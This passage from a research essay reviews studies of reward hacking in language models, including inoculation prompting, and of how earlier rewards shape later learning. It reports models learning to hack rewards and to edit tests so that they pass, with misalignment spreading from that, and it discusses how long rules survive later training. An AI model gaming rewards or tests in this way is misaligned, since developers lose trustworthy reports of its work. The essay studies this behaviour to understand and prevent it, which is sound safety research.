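Jose and Stastny also tried giving the permission before the reward training. They trained the model on about 56,000 invented essays, articles and other documents that described hacking as compatible with good behavior. The model then spoke favorably of hacking and defended that view when challenged. But when it learned to hack, its misalignment scores were 0.37 to 0.55, worse than those of models that had never seen the documents. Like the students who described a schedule correctly but did not press to match it, the model stated a belief that did not determine what it learned. Documents could affect later learning if they created a new connection.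 When they linked hacking to a particular view of ethics, models that learned to hack adopted that view.

Other results with reward-driven training are less encouraging:

- Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, found no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models they tested, according to Jose and Stastny.
- *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* cites work by Wong and colleagues in which it gave only partial protection against hacking, though it also notes that Anthropic has described using the technique to train Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.
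- In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model trained on coding tasks without safeguards hacked 49.8% of the time, and inoculation reduced hacking "only partially and inconsistently".
- Khalifa and colleagues found that it nearly eliminated hacking once they removed the request, but the model solved fewer puzzles early in training and only partly recovered.

One reason for the difference may be that in reward-driven training, the model learns from its own attempts. Prompting it to hack produces more hacks, which can speed up the learning the prompt is meant to limit. In supervised fine-tuning, the examples are the same regardless of the prompt.

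### How earlier rewards affect later learning

In the update example, a model's history matters only through its current probability of editing the test. Schulz (2026) found in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* that history can also matter in another way. Schulz gave two copies of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, the same rewards in the same order, but only one copy's rewards depended on its answers. Matthews, Shimoff and colleagues paired students in a similar way in their 1977 experiment, although the partner still had to press to collect each point.

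The models played a two-turn game in eight pairs of copies, answering A or B each turn. The first copy in each pair earned a reward 90% of the time for "B, then A" and 10% of the time for any other sequence. The second copy received whatever the first had received, regardless of its own answers. Either copy lost 0.2 for starting with B. The first copies answered "B, then A" in 4,039 of 4,096 plays, and the second copies did so in 634.

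Both copies then learned a new version of the game, with new symbols and rewards that depended on their answers. The first copies improved by an average of 4 percentage points more than the second and did better in all eight pairs. Copies that had not learned from rewards in the first game did about as well as the second copies, so the difference was mostly a benefit of having had control over rewards.

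The copies in the first experiment had also practiced different answers, which might have helped them. In a second experiment, Schulz therefore trained both copies on identical answers written in advance, with the same number of rewards. One copy was rewarded for a particular sequence, and the other was rewarded at random. The copy whose rewards depended on its answers learned a new three-answer task faster in all 16 pairs, by nearly 9 percentage points.

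The game in these experiments never recommended an answer, so they don't test a prompt against a reward. They do complicate the history explanation, because two copies with the same number of rewards learned at different speeds. The amount of past reward is therefore not enough to predict how a model will adapt. On two of the four sequences tested in the first experiment, the first copies began behind their partners and overtook them within four updates. Two models that are equally likely to obey a prompt could therefore stop obeying it at different speeds.

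Behavioral momentum suggests that a well-rewarded habit is harder to change. Schulz found no sign that the first copies were slower to learn the reverse of the sequence they had been rewarded for. But every copy had also practiced that reverse sequence in another game, and the new game used different symbols, so this is a poor test of persistence. The models were also small, and Schulz trained only part of their weights.

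#### A proposed test of earlier feedback

*Alignment by Socialization* concerns persistence more directly, but its language-model experiment, with human feedback on a rule of conduct first and task-only rewards afterward, is only a proposal. The paper's predictions come from an idealized learner that counts its past rewards. Its chance of breaking the rule is

(1 + rewards for the task) / (2 + all rewards)

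After 100 rewards for following the rule, the learner has about a 1% chance of breaking it. It takes 100 rewards for the task to raise that chance to 50%, but the learner is more likely than not to break the rule at least once within the first 12. Earlier feedback would thus delay a complete reversal much longer than it delays the first violation.

Real networks may not keep a running total of past feedback. The paper's experiments with small networks, which receive two numbers and no text, suggest that how well a rule lasts depends on whether training revisits old examples. After about 21 rewards in each situation for the task alone, a network that kept retraining on its whole history broke the rule 12% of the time. The same kind of network, trained only on the newest example, broke it more than 97% of the time after three or four such rewards. If language models behave the same way, feedback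 from an earlier stage of training will do little to preserve a rule unless developers keep including it.

### Where the human parallel gives no guidance

The human experiments measured whether people kept following a particular instruction, but rarely what else they did after being paid to disobey it. If Skinner was right that rule-following is a single learned class of behavior, rewarding a model for breaking one instruction should make it less likely to follow others. The way misbehavior spreads from hacking looks somewhat like this, but the models in Jose and Stastny's experiment had been given hints about how to hack, not told to avoid it. A direct test would reward a model for breaking one explicit instruction and then measure how well it follows unrelated ones.

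Under the social explanation, inoculation tells a model that hacking is acceptable and so changes what its developers appear to want, which lets the model hack without acting against them. Kissi and colleagues' participants persisted far more under an order than under a description, but nobody paid them to break the order or checked whether breaking it affected their conduct elsewhere. The results therefore don't show whether permission would limit the spread of misconduct to other situations.

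The laboratory also has no equivalent of removing a prompt, because a student remembers a withdrawn instruction and may go on following it or wonder why it was withdrawn. A developer can train a model under one prompt and use it under another, and the model has no record of the first except in its weights. Whether behavior learned under one prompt will appear under the other depends on how similarly the model treats the two prompts, and studies of how long people obey an instruction provide very little evidence about that.
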